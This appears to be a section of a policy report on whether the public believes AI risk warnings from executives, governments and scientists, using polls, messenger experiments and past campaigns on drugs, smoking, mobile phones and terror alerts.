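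How much a warning should persuade a listener depends on how likely the executive would be to give it if it were false. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the technology is gravely dangerous. She expects the executive to warn the public 60% of the time if the danger is real, but only 10% of the time if it isn't, because warnings put off customers. After hearing a warning, she should raise her estimate to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60%.

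Then she learns that warnings attract investors, and decides that the executive would give one half the time even if the danger were imaginary. The same calculation now gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 23%. His words are the same in both cases, but with these invented numbers, the second warning should barely raise her estimate above the 20% she started with.

By this standard, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a strong signal because he gave up his job. He also wrote that his post was not a marketing ploy, but Interia reports that this did not convince every commentator. The staff statement is harder to interpret. A company gave up little by signing it, since it asked for tools that would apply to all its rivals too. Nolan reports that, according to experts, no company can credibly slow down alone because it would lose ground to less cautious ones. That would lead both sincere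 people and a cynical company to ask for such tools.

Some employees evidently thought signing was risky. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), listed 1,134 signers on the day of publication, and 267 of them, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Anonymous signatures suggest real worry, but the public can't judge who is worried. The signers also disagree with one another, according to The Decoder, and their brief text left plenty of room for that.

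Anthropic's other positions that summer show how a company's warnings can coincide with its commercial interests. A few days before the staff statement, it declined to sign an industry letter supporting open models, which anyone can download and run. In its own position paper, it warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which competitors train a model on the outputs of another company's model. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic also denied ever having advocated a ban on open models. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue whether or not it prevented an attack.

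Within a day of his warning, Wang promoted Meta in a follow-up post, saying that he was proud of its work on safety, including its delay of a model called Muse, and that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever" (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)). The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. On the day of Wang's first post, Musk, whose own company sells the chatbot Grok, announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). It is unclear whether Musk's post was a warning.

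### Whether people believe the warning and the person giving it

Americans seem to accept much of what AI companies say about danger without trusting the companies to deal with it. The most direct test is Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), which quoted Musk's claim that AI is a fundamental existential danger and asked people to respond in their own words. Many respondents took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. The poll ran from 23 March to 3 April 2026, before the summer's incidents.

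When the same poll described a forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, 48% of respondents expressed fear or firm opposition. All respondents saw the quotations, so neither result shows how people would have answered without them, or whether Musk's name made his claim more or less convincing.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, found a similar split. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. While 55% said a slowdown would be good, 13% said it would be bad. But 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

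One explanation is that people believed the companies' warnings and concluded that the companies were behaving irresponsibly. Another is that they already distrusted AI, and the calls for a slowdown matched what they already wanted. Two polls give the second explanation some support. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and had little trust in it, and Gallup (2026) found that most had little or no trust in how businesses use it.

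Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, favours the first explanation, taking a Politico poll from September as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Interia's breakdown is less dramatic, because the 63% who saw a serious threat include 26% who called it moderate, 20% who called it significant and 17% who thought humanity's destruction almost certain. These ratings also don't show where respondents got their views of the danger.

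Technology leaders who warn about AI do not seem to earn much personal trust by doing so. CNBC and Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft ranked highest at 35%, followed by Altman at 31%, Musk at 30% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at 29%. More than two-thirds distrusted Amodei, according to Common Dreams (2026), although he had warned about AI more insistently than most of the others. The percentages suggest that respondents had to choose between trust and distrust, so someone who had never heard of Amodei may have counted as distrusting him.

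His company, Anthropic, does better, ranking 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the Axios Harris poll of May 2026. The ranking covers general reputation rather than honesty about danger, so it could reflect a good product as easily as a reward for candour. Axios (2026) also reports that Republicans trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with 1 point in 2024.

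In Engagious' July focus groups, executives' warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives, so trusting a company more does not seem to mean believing its warnings more. If this pattern isn't just chance in small groups, conservatives may respect these executives as businesspeople but suspect that their warnings are a sales pitch or a request for regulation. Liberals may dislike the companies and find an admission of danger believable for that reason.

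None of the polls asked people whether they thought the warnings were advertising. Researchers could test this with a survey experiment that gives random groups the same paragraph about losing control of AI. One group would read that it came from a chief executive, a second would also be reminded that his company was raising money, and a third would read that the writer had just resigned. If the reminder made little difference, the suspicion that the warnings are advertising would matter less to the public than it does to journalists.

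## Are governments more believable messengers?

Governments don't sell chatbots, so people who suspect that a chief executive's warning about AI is an advertisement might believe the same warning from a minister. There is very little direct evidence on whether they do. At least two experiments have varied who delivers a message about AI, but only one, in China, included a government, and its results seem to be unpublished. Most of the other evidence comes from polls that ask people whom they trust to regulate AI. Trust in a regulator is related to trust in a messenger, but a person can expect a ministry to write bad rules and still believe what it says about a scam.

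### What a government can offer

A government's most obvious advantage is reach, but people with no interest in AI may ignore a leaflet delivered to their door. In June 2023 the German government's press office commissioned a telephone survey of 1,506 people about AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each answer to the others that help predict it. Whether people had heard of the European Union's planned AI rules depended mainly on how interested they were in AI and whether they looked for information about it. Public announcements about the rules had apparently reached mostly people already paying attention.

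The researchers fixed some of the directions in the diagram beforehand. They allowed awareness of the rules to depend on interest in AI, but not the reverse, so the analysis could not have shown that hearing about the rules made people more interested.

A government can also get its police, schools and cyber agency to give the same advice. Two online experiments with 599 residents of China, reported in *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, offer some evidence that consistent advice helps. Participants trusted disaster warnings from the government more than those from an AI system. When both gave the same warning, trust rose further and people were more inclined to protect themselves. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

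These experiments were about disasters such as floods, not the risks of AI. They also compared the government with a machine, so the results don't show whether people trust officials more than scientists or charities. Anticipated regret might motivate people to guard against fraud, since hanging up on a suspicious caller takes almost no effort. It should matter less for loss of control of AI, because there is no household precaution to regret skipping.

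A government may have no product to sell, but it may want to attract AI companies, pass a bill or win an election. Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, writes in The Manila Times that people worry about governments using AI for surveillance. As with an executive's warning, listeners should ask how likely the government would be to give it if the danger were small. A government that has spent years courting AI companies has something to lose by calling their products dangerous, so its warning should count for more than one from a government that wants new powers over the internet.

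### Experiments that change the sender

The larger of the two AI experiments compared scientists with a news outlet as sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of entire countries. Within each pair, one text credited the claims to scientists and the other to a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

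Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered ratings by 30.4 points when it came from the news and by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist. The positive text raised them by 20.7 and 20.4 points, respectively. Changing the messenger therefore made a difference of at most 2 points, far less than the effect of the content.

The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and chance alone would produce about one such difference among so many outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues write in their discussion that the messenger generally did matter, but this contradicts their abstract and results, so it is probably a slip. They also cite an earlier study of household heating choices, in which the framing of the message made a difference but the choice among four messengers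 did not.

Messengers may still matter. The two labels were only a few words in a paragraph, and the news version reported the same scientific findings, so many readers may have treated both as coming from scientists. The experiment also included no source with an obvious stake in the answer. Readers might react much more strongly to the name of a president or an AI company. Brodeur and colleagues list trust in governments and technology companies among the questions for future research.

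In the negative condition, the messenger changed the effect by about 7%. If naming a government as the sender mattered as little, a less persuasive sender would easily make up for the difference by reaching twice as many equally attentive people.

The Chinese experiment included the sources that Brodeur and colleagues left out. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 test with 635 adults from an online panel. Each participant saw one mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a "visible" or "invisible" risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or "science key opinion leaders", who are popular online commentators on science. This made 12 groups of about 53 people each.

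Participants had to keep the post on screen for 40 seconds. Before and after reading it, they rated their trust in AI and in science. They also rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI. Because every group read a warning, the experiment can test whether a government's post frightens people more than a company's, but not how much either post frightens people compared with reading nothing.

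Zhang has published the raw data, but the paper interpreting them does not seem to be public. The size of messenger effect the study could detect can still be calculated. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of n people each, the true difference has to be about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread).

With two groups of 53, the smallest difference the Chinese study could reliably detect is 0.54 standard deviations. Combining the two kinds of risk gives about 106 people per source and lowers that to 0.38. If answers on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is typical, the gap between governments and scientists would have to be about 0.6 points for the study to detect it. In the American experiment of May 2024, reading a whole article on AI's risks instead of nothing moved attitudes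 by 0.67 to 0.80 points. The Chinese study could therefore detect a large messenger effect but would probably miss a modest one. If the paper reports no difference between governments and scientists, that will be weak evidence that none exists.

The forced 40-second viewing time also matters, because real users can scroll past an official post. The country matters too, because people in China may trust official sources more than people elsewhere do, or be more reluctant to criticise them in a survey.

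The only other hint comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's tests. Articles from trusted news outlets seemed to raise awareness more, but the outlets carried different articles, so the content may explain the difference.

### How far people trust governments on AI

Polls about trust have conflicting results, partly because their questions differ. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China about trust in institutions that might govern AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival country's government least. The European Union, technology firms and research institutes ranked in between.

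This ranking seems to favor official campaigns, but governments can rank first without most people trusting them. An earlier American survey found less trust in governments than in companies or AI products. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 adults. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 3.09 for governments, 3.42 for companies, and 3.99 for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The question was oddly worded, since it described governments and companies as "parts" of AI systems.

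The same people were more positive about governments' abilities, with an average agreement of 4.79 that governments have the power to enforce AI rules effectively. This matters for efficacy because a campaign would face an audience that thinks the government could act but doesn't trust it much.

Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trust government more want stricter rules on AI, but only after a statistical adjustment for trust in companies and in AI technology. With that adjustment, each standard deviation of extra trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down. Their measure of trust in government combines a plain question about trust with two about the power to regulate. Without the adjustment, people who reported more trust on the plain question tended to be less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28.

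The reversal occurs because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.68), and people who trust companies see less need to restrain AI. A campaign that made citizens trust the authorities more might therefore make them less worried about AI in general. These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show what would happen if a government gained trust.

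People who trust governments were also less worried about AI, with a correlation of −0.31. Consistent with this, Li's surveys found that people who see AI as beneficial trusted a wide range of institutions more. In principle, this pattern makes official warnings more effective, because the people most likely to believe them have the most room to become more concerned. The most worried people may dismiss the warnings, but they don't need persuading that AI is dangerous.

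Respondents in the AIMS survey also leaned towards supporting "public campaigns to slow down AI development", with an average of 4.88 out of 7, but many may have had campaigns by protest groups in mind rather than government ones.

Trust in government also varies between countries. Woods reports that in the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, 39% of Americans said they trust the government to do what is right, compared with at least half of respondents in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden. This is a reason to doubt that Americans would receive a copy of Sweden's crisis leaflet as warmly as Swedes received the original.

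### Whether scientists would do better

Some evidence favours using scientists as messengers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reported that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Li, however, found that Americans trusted research institutes less than their own government. The results may differ because Li asked about institutions in global governance, and because "independent experts" is a more flattering description than the name of any real institution.

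The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans in a national survey viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The researchers asked about credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. Doubts about prudence were the main cause of the low ratings, because people thought that AI science was having unintended consequences. Views did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as people became more used to AI.

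This finding may be less damaging for warnings than it looks. People who think AI scientists are reckless might still believe them when they admit to a danger, as with the company staff who warned about their own work. They would have more reason to doubt them when they say everything is under control. This is a guess, because the survey measured general impressions and did not test any message. For a spokesperson, a government would probably be safer with a scientist who studies AI's effects and doesn't work for a company.

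### Party loyalty

In the United States, what "the government" means to each party depends on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares the shares of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively in two surveys, one taken before Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president and one after.

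| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |

The national figure moved only 5 points in two years, but the gap between the parties swung by 29. Both Democrats and Republicans were mostly reacting to the change of administration rather than to anything they had learned about how well officials understand AI. A government campaign would have met the most scepticism among Republicans in 2024, but would meet the most among Democrats in 2026.

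Another Pew survey, from March 2025, had already found the new pattern. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew worded the question differently in the two surveys, so the difference between their national figures does not show that trust collapsed during 2025.

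Newer polls also suggest that the president would be a divisive messenger. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The opposition would not be an easy substitute, since few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

Low trust matters more if people change their views to match their party's. The evidence that party cues, or signals of where a party stands, have this effect comes from subjects other than AI. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments about an imaginary trade agreement and randomly varied which parties backed it. People supported it less when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. If people respond the same way on AI, a president who campaigns for a safety law could reduce support for it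 among people who would otherwise have liked it. They may not, though, because trade has been a partisan subject for much longer than AI.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies which party gives a warning about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closest. To test whether people discount bad news about their own side, the researchers had some Americans read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others read about the same behaviour by Republicans. They did not test how people react to a warning from their own party.

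Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what Republican voters thought about regulation when their president clearly opposed it. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a survey taken around the time the White House published a plan opposing AI regulation. Majorities in both parties were open to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, yet they favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. In Navigator Research's poll more than a year later, 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation, compared with 74% of Democrats and 56% of independents.

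So Republicans did not simply follow Trump, at least on the broad question. Some may never have heard his position, and others may have wanted rules even more before he took it. In a May 2026 survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Having a president who promotes AI may have had a small effect, or Republicans may have liked what they saw of the technology.

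Researchers disagree about how partisan AI has become. Dror Walter, who led the Annenberg study, said that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* that people's views of AI did not closely follow their party. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada whose beliefs lined up with their politics. Its questions were about who would win and lose economically from AI, which is close to what the parties already argue about.

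These findings are easier to reconcile if worry about AI and trust in the government to deal with it are separate. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but the two groups disagreed sharply over whether the government could be trusted to deal with it. Similarly, in the German survey, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate.

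### Where an official voice helps and where it could cost

The case for official messages is strongest for fraud. The police receive victims' reports, so they know things about scams that most charities and scientists don't. The advice is also easy to follow, and even people who distrust the government can check a suspicious call that sounds like a relative by calling back on a known number. Opposition to voice-cloning fraud isn't partisan in the United States, which may be why a Democrat and a Republican could sponsor an awareness bill together. Cyber-attacks on public services are a similar case, because people need to hear from whoever runs the response.

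Governments have a harder time being believable about loss of control, because officials have no special knowledge of whether future AI systems will escape human oversight, and many experts dispute how likely that is. If a government made confident claims about extinction and later looked foolish, people might pay less attention to its fraud warnings. In the United States, a campaign could also turn a worry that both parties now share into one associated with a single party.

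As an invented example, suppose each party has the loyalty of 40% of adults and the other 20% support neither. A president's campaign makes 5% of his own supporters and 2% of the unaffiliated more worried, but leads 4% of the other party to dismiss the danger. The net gain is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 percentage points. A warning that both parties signed would gain 2 points even if it persuaded only 2% of each group. An administration known for promoting AI might do better among its own supporters, who would have no reason to suspect it of hostility to the industry.

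Governments could also pay for a message and leave the writing to independent scientists, as they did with the *International AI Safety Report*. The message would then have a government's reach and come from the kind of expert that Navigator Research's respondents preferred. This would work less well if readers thought government funding compromised the scientists' independence, so the contract would have to let the scientists publish conclusions that embarrass ministers.

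## What government campaigns on other risks achieved

Participants in most studies of AI warnings had agreed to read them, but a government can't make its citizens pay attention. Its campaign runs for months alongside other programmes and commercials, many viewers look at their phones when the adverts come on, and some people hear about the campaign only through hostile press coverage. Without an evaluated AI campaign to go by, the best evidence on how warnings work in these conditions comes from campaigns on other risks.

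How far that evidence applies depends on how closely each risk resembles AI. People are likely to respond differently if experts dispute the danger, if there is a simple way to protect themselves, or if political parties disagree about it. The table gives a rough judgement on each of these points.

| Official message | Do experts agree on the danger? | Is there a simple thing to do? | Do parties dispute it? |
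|---|---|---|---|
| US adverts against youth drug use, from 1998 | Mostly | Yes, refuse drugs | Little |
| US adverts against smoking, from 2012 | Yes | Yes, quit, with a free helpline | Little |
| UK leaflets on mobile phones and health, 2000 | No | Yes, make shorter calls | Little |
| US terror alerts, 2001–2004 | On the danger, but not on when or where | Hardly | Yes |
| Warnings about AI voice cloning | Yes | Yes, call the person back | Little |
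| Warnings about loss of control of AI | No | No | Partly |

As a subject for a public campaign, AI voice cloning looks a lot like smoking. None of these campaigns matches loss of control over AI in every respect, but the phone leaflets also dealt with scientific uncertainty, and the terror alerts also gave households nothing useful to do.

### A billion dollars of adverts against drugs

Congress gave the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The White House drug policy office ran the campaign to stop young people from starting to use drugs, especially marijuana, and to persuade occasional users to quit. Orwin, Cadell and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (2006) that the campaign bought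 enough advertising from September 1999 to June 2004 for the average young person to see 2.5 adverts a week, or more than 600 over those 58 months.

Congress also required an evaluation, and the research firm Westat received $42.7 million to do it, about 3.5% of the campaign's own funding. Interviewers visited young people at home up to four times over several years. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports that the survey included 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 in the first round and 5,126 in the last. The interviewers played the adverts on a laptop and asked which ones people remembered. In later rounds they sometimes included an advert that had never aired, to see how many people would claim to remember it.

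The adverts ran nationwide, so the researchers could not choose at random who saw them. They compared young people who had seen many adverts with others who had seen few but who, judging by everything else the survey recorded, had been about equally likely to see them. They also checked whether exposure at one interview predicted attitudes and drug use at the next. This approach is weaker than random assignment, and nobody had surveyed the same people before the campaign, but GAO's social scientists reviewed the methods and judged the results credible.

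The campaign did very well on the measures that advertisers care about. The share of young people who remembered seeing specific television adverts at least weekly rose from 37% in 2000 to 74% in early 2004. Recognition of the campaign's slogan rose from 61% to 89%, and viewers rated the adverts favourably. The campaign would have easily passed on two of the measures in the US Senate's AI awareness bill, reach and satisfaction.

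But young people who saw more of the adverts were no less likely to start using marijuana, and those who already used it were no more likely to stop. Anti-drug beliefs did strengthen over the period among young people who had never tried marijuana, and marijuana use fell between 2002 and 2004. Orwin and colleagues found no evidence that exposure to the campaign caused either change, but a government that relied on national polls could easily have claimed credit for both.

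There were also signs of a boomerang effect. Through most of the campaign, more exposure to the adverts predicted weaker anti-drug norms later and a stronger impression that other young people were using marijuana. One plausible reason is that viewers saw how much the government was spending to discourage teenage drug use and concluded that it must be common.

Orwin and colleagues also report that exposure in the later phase of the campaign may have led more young people to start using marijuana. GAO describes these effects as small and limited to some periods and subgroups, so they could be due to chance. The effect on norms lasted longer and deserves more weight. The drug policy office rejected all the findings, while GAO advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until the office had credible evidence of an approach that worked.

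The office had already tried to fix the campaign. In October 2002 it switched entirely to adverts about the harms of marijuana, aimed them at 14- to 16-year-olds, and tested every television advert before broadcasting it. The evaluators still found little sign of a benefit. The campaign did better with parents, who talked to their children about drugs more often, but there was little evidence that this changed what the children believed or did.

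A later version, "Above the Influence", may have worked for some people. *Exposure to the Above the Influence Antidrug Advertisements and Adolescent Marijuana Use* (Carpenter and Pechmann, 2011) compared 210 American media markets (areas that receive the same local stations) from 2006 to 2008. It found that eighth-grade girls, who are about 13, were less likely to use marijuana where there was more advertising, with an odds ratio of 0.67. If 10% of these girls would otherwise have used the drug, that would lower the figure to about 7%. This benefit was for one sex in one school year, so it calls for the same caution as a harm found in one subgroup.

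The lesson about norms applies best to the everyday misuse of AI. Pupils who see an advert against making fake images of classmates also learn that other pupils make them. The lesson applies much less to loss of control, since nobody watching the advert could build a dangerous system, and since teenagers may resist official advice more than adults do. As with campaigns on other risks, people can remember the message of any AI campaign without being changed by it.

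### Adverts that got smokers to try quitting

In March 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched Tips From Former Smokers. For three months, television adverts showed real people living with the damage smoking had done to them. For *Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign*, McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2013) surveyed 3,051 smokers and 2,220 non-smokers before and after the campaign. Among the smokers, 78% remembered seeing at least one advert. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%, equivalent to about 1.64 million more people nationally.

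The evaluation came closest to measuring public opinion in its results for non-smokers, whose behaviour also changed. The share of non-smokers who had recommended quitting to someone rose from 2.6% to 5.1%, and the share of people who had talked to friends and family about the dangers of smoking rose from 31.9% to 35.2%. If that 3.3-point rise came entirely from the roughly three-quarters who had seen an advert, the rise among them was about 4.4 points.

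That was a before-and-after study with no comparison group, so a tax rise or a news story in the same months could explain part of the change. Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020) used a better design in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*. The amount of advertising varied between media markets and over time, so they could compare smokers exposed to heavy advertising with smokers exposed to little, using 35,275 survey responses from 9,653 smokers between 2012 and 2018.

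The researchers measured the campaign's dose in gross rating points, where one point means that 1% of a market's audience saw an advert once. The average dose of 1,200 points a quarter is therefore about 12 viewings per person. That dose was associated with a 3.9 percentage point increase in the share of smokers trying to quit in a given quarter. The model predicts that 39.7% would try at 4,000 points, compared with 32.5% with no adverts, so more than tripling the dose would less than double the effect. They built diminishing returns into the model, so this pattern reflects their assumption as much as the data.

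The anti-drug campaign bought about 32 exposures per young person per quarter, well over twice as many, though that figure includes radio, magazines and other media as well as television. Spending more on adverts evidently doesn't make an ineffective message work.

The CDC ran the campaign and its staff co-wrote the evaluations, so the results call for some caution. But Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, repeated the analysis with a separate national health survey and again found more attempts to quit where there was more advertising. The CDC also ran a randomised field trial of heavier advertising for its campaign in 2013, which McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2015) describe in *Increasing the dose of television advertising in a national antismoking media campaign*. A government that feels unable to leave any region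 without an AI warning could similarly choose by lottery which regions see it more often.

The Tips From Former Smokers campaign ran in very favourable conditions. Smokers already knew that smoking was dangerous, so the adverts didn't have to persuade them of it. Many viewers already wanted to quit, the adverts sent them to a free helpline, and no serious scientists were publicly denying the danger. A campaign about cloned voices would have most of these advantages, but an advert about losing control of AI would have none of them. It also couldn't show a victim describing what had happened to her, as the Tips adverts did.

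### Precautionary advice about mobile phones

In 2000 the British government faced a question quite similar to the one governments now face with AI. Mobile phones were spreading fast, some people feared that the technology was harming them, and scientists could neither show that it did nor rule it out. An independent expert group chaired by William Stewart recommended a precautionary approach and clear, widely distributed information. The Department of Health then produced two leaflets, one about phones and one about the masts, or base stations, that serve them.

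The phone leaflet said there were significant gaps in scientific knowledge. It advised people to keep calls short, asked under-16s to avoid non-essential calls, and suggested that buyers compare how much radio energy the body absorbs from different handsets. A later edition from the Department of Health kept the advice for under-16s and told worried readers they could use hands-free kits or send texts.

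For *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)*, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues (2007) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,742 people about the leaflets. Their later article, *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, reports that 15% had come across the phone leaflet and 10% the one about base stations. That is a small fraction of what a paid television campaign reached, though some people may have read a leaflet and forgotten it.

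People who knew of the leaflets were generally more concerned about the risk. The leaflets were apparently meant to calm people, so they may have had a boomerang effect, but the survey can't establish this. People were surveyed only once, and those already worried about a risk are more likely to pick up a leaflet about it.

In the later study, 173 people in England read a short account of the government's approach and then judged the three pieces of advice. For each piece, between 50% and 60% said it slightly or greatly increased their concern. These are people's own judgements of whether they had changed, which is the weakest kind of evidence on AI warnings too. Another reason to doubt the result is that people's reactions to the advice did not correlate significantly with how worried they were about phones or whether they planned to change how they used them.

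Some participants in the same study read that the government was acting because of scientific uncertainty, and others that it was acting because the public was concerned. The reason made no significant difference, and neither did mentioning the benefits of phones alongside the risks. So balancing a warning with a paragraph on benefits, as British ministers do with AI, may not soften it much. With 173 participants, though, the study could have detected only fairly large differences.

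*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) provides stronger evidence on cause. In its main experiment, 246 students and staff at the University of Innsbruck read a few lines about "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from phones and masts. The text said that there was a widespread debate and that an international commission considered current limits adequate. Three randomly chosen groups each read one more sentence, about a different precaution: that the commission still recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, that many communities wanted masts kept away from schools and hospitals, or that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter.

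All three groups said they felt more threatened than the people who had read about no precaution. Readers seem to have taken the precautions as a sign that there was a danger. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the effect was small, and the precautions explain only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Still, Wiedemann and Schütz point out that it is the opposite of what policymakers hope for.

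If people reason about AI in the same way, a government may raise concern without running any campaign. When the Cabinet Office promised in October 2026 to plan for incidents involving AI agents, people who heard about it could have concluded that officials thought such incidents were likely.

Some participants also read that scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. That sentence had no detectable effect on any outcome, which is encouraging for a government that wants to be honest about how much experts disagree on AI. However, Wiedemann and Schütz suspect that a single sentence may have been too weak to have an effect. In the AI Impacts poll, full counterarguments did seem to lower people's estimates of the danger.

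In another experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in deciding where masts should go. People who read about this had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health, and felt no safer. This suggests that a citizens' assembly on AI may not build trust just by existing. But the participants only read a sentence about a consultation rather than taking part in one, and the text presented local authorities as at odds with a commission that had just called the limits adequate.

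Most later research also finds that advice about precautions makes people see more risk. The 2018 article *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (a nocebo response is a symptom brought on by expecting harm) describes the evidence as apparently robust, with exceptions. In one exception, people saw more risk after reading any brochure about electromagnetic fields, even a purely technical one. If that is right, the subject worries people more than the advice does, and a leaflet about AI might worry readers even if it avoided alarming language.

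People's trust in whoever proposes a precaution also seems to affect how strongly they take it as a sign of danger, according to focus groups reported in *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (Timotijevic and Barnett, 2006). Where trust was low, some participants saw an admission of uncertainty as a way of dodging responsibility.

AI risk involves much the same uncertainty, and much the same suspicion that officials know more than they admit. But people have no equivalent of making shorter calls to protect themselves from loss of control. The aims also differ. For the Department of Health, a more worried public was a failure, while for Barten and others who want official warnings about extinction, it would be a success.

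### Terror alerts and the president's popularity

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government repeatedly issued public alerts about terrorism, often with no instruction except to be watchful. Robb Willer, then a sociology graduate student at Cornell University, compared the dates of every alert The Washington Post reported between February 2001 and May 2004 with 131 Gallup polls. He found that President George W. Bush's approval rating tended to rise after an alert, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). The average rise was nearly three points, according to The New York Sun's *Election Desk*.

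Alerts didn't come at random, though. They coincided with frightening news about plots, and sometimes with preparations for war, either of which could have raised the president's ratings without the alert. Surveys of the whole country and of Michigan in much the same period found instead that alerts had no effect on presidential approval, although they generally made people more concerned about another attack. Media reports of a high threat, such as new videos of Osama bin Laden, did raise both fear of an attack and support for Bush. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that official alerts raised concern, but much weaker that they helped the president.

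Any political benefit also seems to have depended on the political circumstances at the time. Willer and a colleague ran an online experiment before the 2008 election, expecting a threat of terrorism to increase support for conservatives, as most earlier research had suggested. They did not find the expected gain for John McCain, the Republican candidate, and Willer suggested that discontent with Bush's approach to terrorism might be the reason.

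Alerts about terrorism pointed to a foreign enemy, and the president could present himself as the country's protector. A government might gain in the same way from warning that hostile states are using AI to attack hospitals. A warning about losing control of AI would fit this pattern badly, because the danger would come from domestic companies. Even a small gain in popularity would let opponents say that ministers are frightening people for votes. In a country as divided over its government as the United States, many people would believe them.

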